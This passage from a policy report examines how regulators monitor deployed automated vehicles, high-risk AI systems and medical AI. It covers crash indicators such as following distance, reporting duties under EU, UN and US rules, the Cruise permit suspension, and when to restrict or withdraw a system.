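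These are good scores for recognising crashes, but predicting them is a different task. In a rear-end crash the gap shrinks to nothing, so an indicator measured just before impact is partly detecting the crash itself. The AUC also doesn't reflect how rare crashes are. If the indicator's values follow bell curves of the same width for crashes and normal driving, an AUC of 0.883 means it can catch 80% of crashes while flagging 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, that means 25,000 false warnings for every crash it catches.

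A regulator, however, needs to know whether a fleet that starts leaving shorter gaps will later crash more often, which doesn't require predicting individual crashes. To find out, researchers would have to compare the gaps that many fleets or software versions leave in one period with their crash rates in the next. This is hard because crashes are rare. At Waymo's published rate, a version that drove ten million miles would have about seven injury crashes, so chance could easily make the safer of two versions look worse.

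Data from human drivers may also be a poor guide to automated driving. A person who follows closely may be distracted and has little time to react, whereas a computer can begin braking within a fraction of a second. The computer may be more likely to crash because it misclassifies an object, which its following distance would not reveal. Once an authority judges manufacturers by following distance, they can also program longer distances without correcting any other fault. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) examines another possible measure, hard braking, as an indicator of crash risk on individual stretches of road. Such work can help find dangerous roads, but a regulator of automated vehicles would still need to compare systems.

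The Commission's indicators are useful for deciding where to look. If gaps suddenly shorten after an update, the maker has a reason to investigate before anyone is hurt. But unchanged gaps are only weak evidence that the crash rate has stayed the same.

### What makers have to report

Makers of driverless vehicles, other high-risk AI systems and medical devices must all report serious harm, but their reporting deadlines and duties to monitor performance differ.

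| Rules | Urgent reports | Monitoring of performance | Ground for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU approval rules for driverless vehicles (2022/1426) | Collisions with an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a set level: without delay | Yearly report, with events per hour or kilometre | Major failings in the maker's safety management that it does not address immediately |
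| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents: within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died | A plan that the provider writes | Breach of the Act, or a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| American rules for medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions: normally within 30 days | A plan, which the FDA recommended in draft guidance | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |

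The vehicle rules are the most specific about performance. The European Commission requires the maker to show each year that the system's record is consistent with the safety assessed before approval. The maker must report within a month if the vehicle drives outside its operating domain or fails to reach a safe stop when necessary. Authorities can ask for the underlying data, and the maker should tell the approval authority if it processed the data before providing them.

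Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and to check whether the system still complies. The provider decides what to measure. It could use the accuracy it declared in the instructions for use as its alarm limit, but the Act does not require this. Reports of serious incidents are also unlikely to reveal that a hiring program is gradually getting worse at recognising good applicants, because no single rejection looks like a serious incident.

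The FDA has asked makers how to measure performance in use. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by Yoo and Bailey, explains that the agency wanted to know which indicators, data sources and review methods work in practice, and what should trigger a further assessment when performance declines. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request placed no duty on makers, but the agency had already urged them in draft guidance to watch for changes in inputs and patients and to plan their response. Yoo and Bailey expected that it might later require such plans in applications.

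The new UN rules on automated driving also rely heavily on reports from vehicles in service. Sidley describes this monitoring as closely linked to the safety case, which makes sense because reports from the road can contradict the case's assumptions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted in April 2026 that the UN text requires a report when a vehicle fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition", its safe stopped state, but not when it reaches that state in an unsafe place. A vehicle that stops just beyond a blind bend could therefore go unreported under this requirement.

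A draft of the UN guidance contains reporting templates and threshold definitions for critical occurrences. "System updates and thresholds" and the practical side of in-service monitoring remain on a list for future work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). American vehicle rules may take longer. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on data reporting and continuous safety monitoring, and is accepting comments until July 2027.

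### When a system has to be withdrawn

None of the grounds for withdrawal in the table includes an error rate. The numbers in these rules mostly determine what a maker must report and how soon. An authority then has to decide whether the reports show a major failing or an unacceptable risk, and the maker can dispute that decision.

A single event can be enough for a regulator to suspend a deployed system. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after a car with a human driver had knocked her into its path. About three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. A rule based only on crash rates would have kept the vehicles on the road, because no crash rate could have justified the decision so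 quickly.

A fixed limit would still have advantages. The maker would know in advance what it had to avoid, and an authority could not keep postponing a decision while it negotiated. Such a limit is feasible for frequent errors, as the suspension at 25 misses shows, but deaths are too rare for it. At the Commission's indicative rate, the small-series fleet of 1,500 vehicles in the earlier example would have an average of 0.45 deaths a year. Even if its true rate were no higher, the fleet would have a 7.5% chance of two or more deaths in a given year, and it would need 22 years to accumulate enough hours to expect ten deaths.

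Withdrawing a system can also cause harm if the alternative is worse. If Waymo's rate of injury crashes doubled, it would still be far below the human benchmark, so replacing its taxis with human drivers would probably lead to more injuries. This is a good argument against automatically withdrawing a system when it falls below the level required for approval. The argument is weaker when the increase has no known cause, because the underlying fault may soon get worse, and weaker still when a safe alternative is readily available. The Swiss clinics could stop using the program on their Philips machines the same day, because two radiologists already read every mammogram.

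An authority can also restrict a system instead of withdrawing it. It might ban a vehicle from driving in fog or at night, or require a doctor to check every result from one type of machine. Restrictions suit drift that affects only part of the operating domain, provided the maker reports results for each part separately. In the Swiss data, overall sensitivity at the common cut-off was 83.8%, and a reader could not tell from that figure that the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers on one type of machine.
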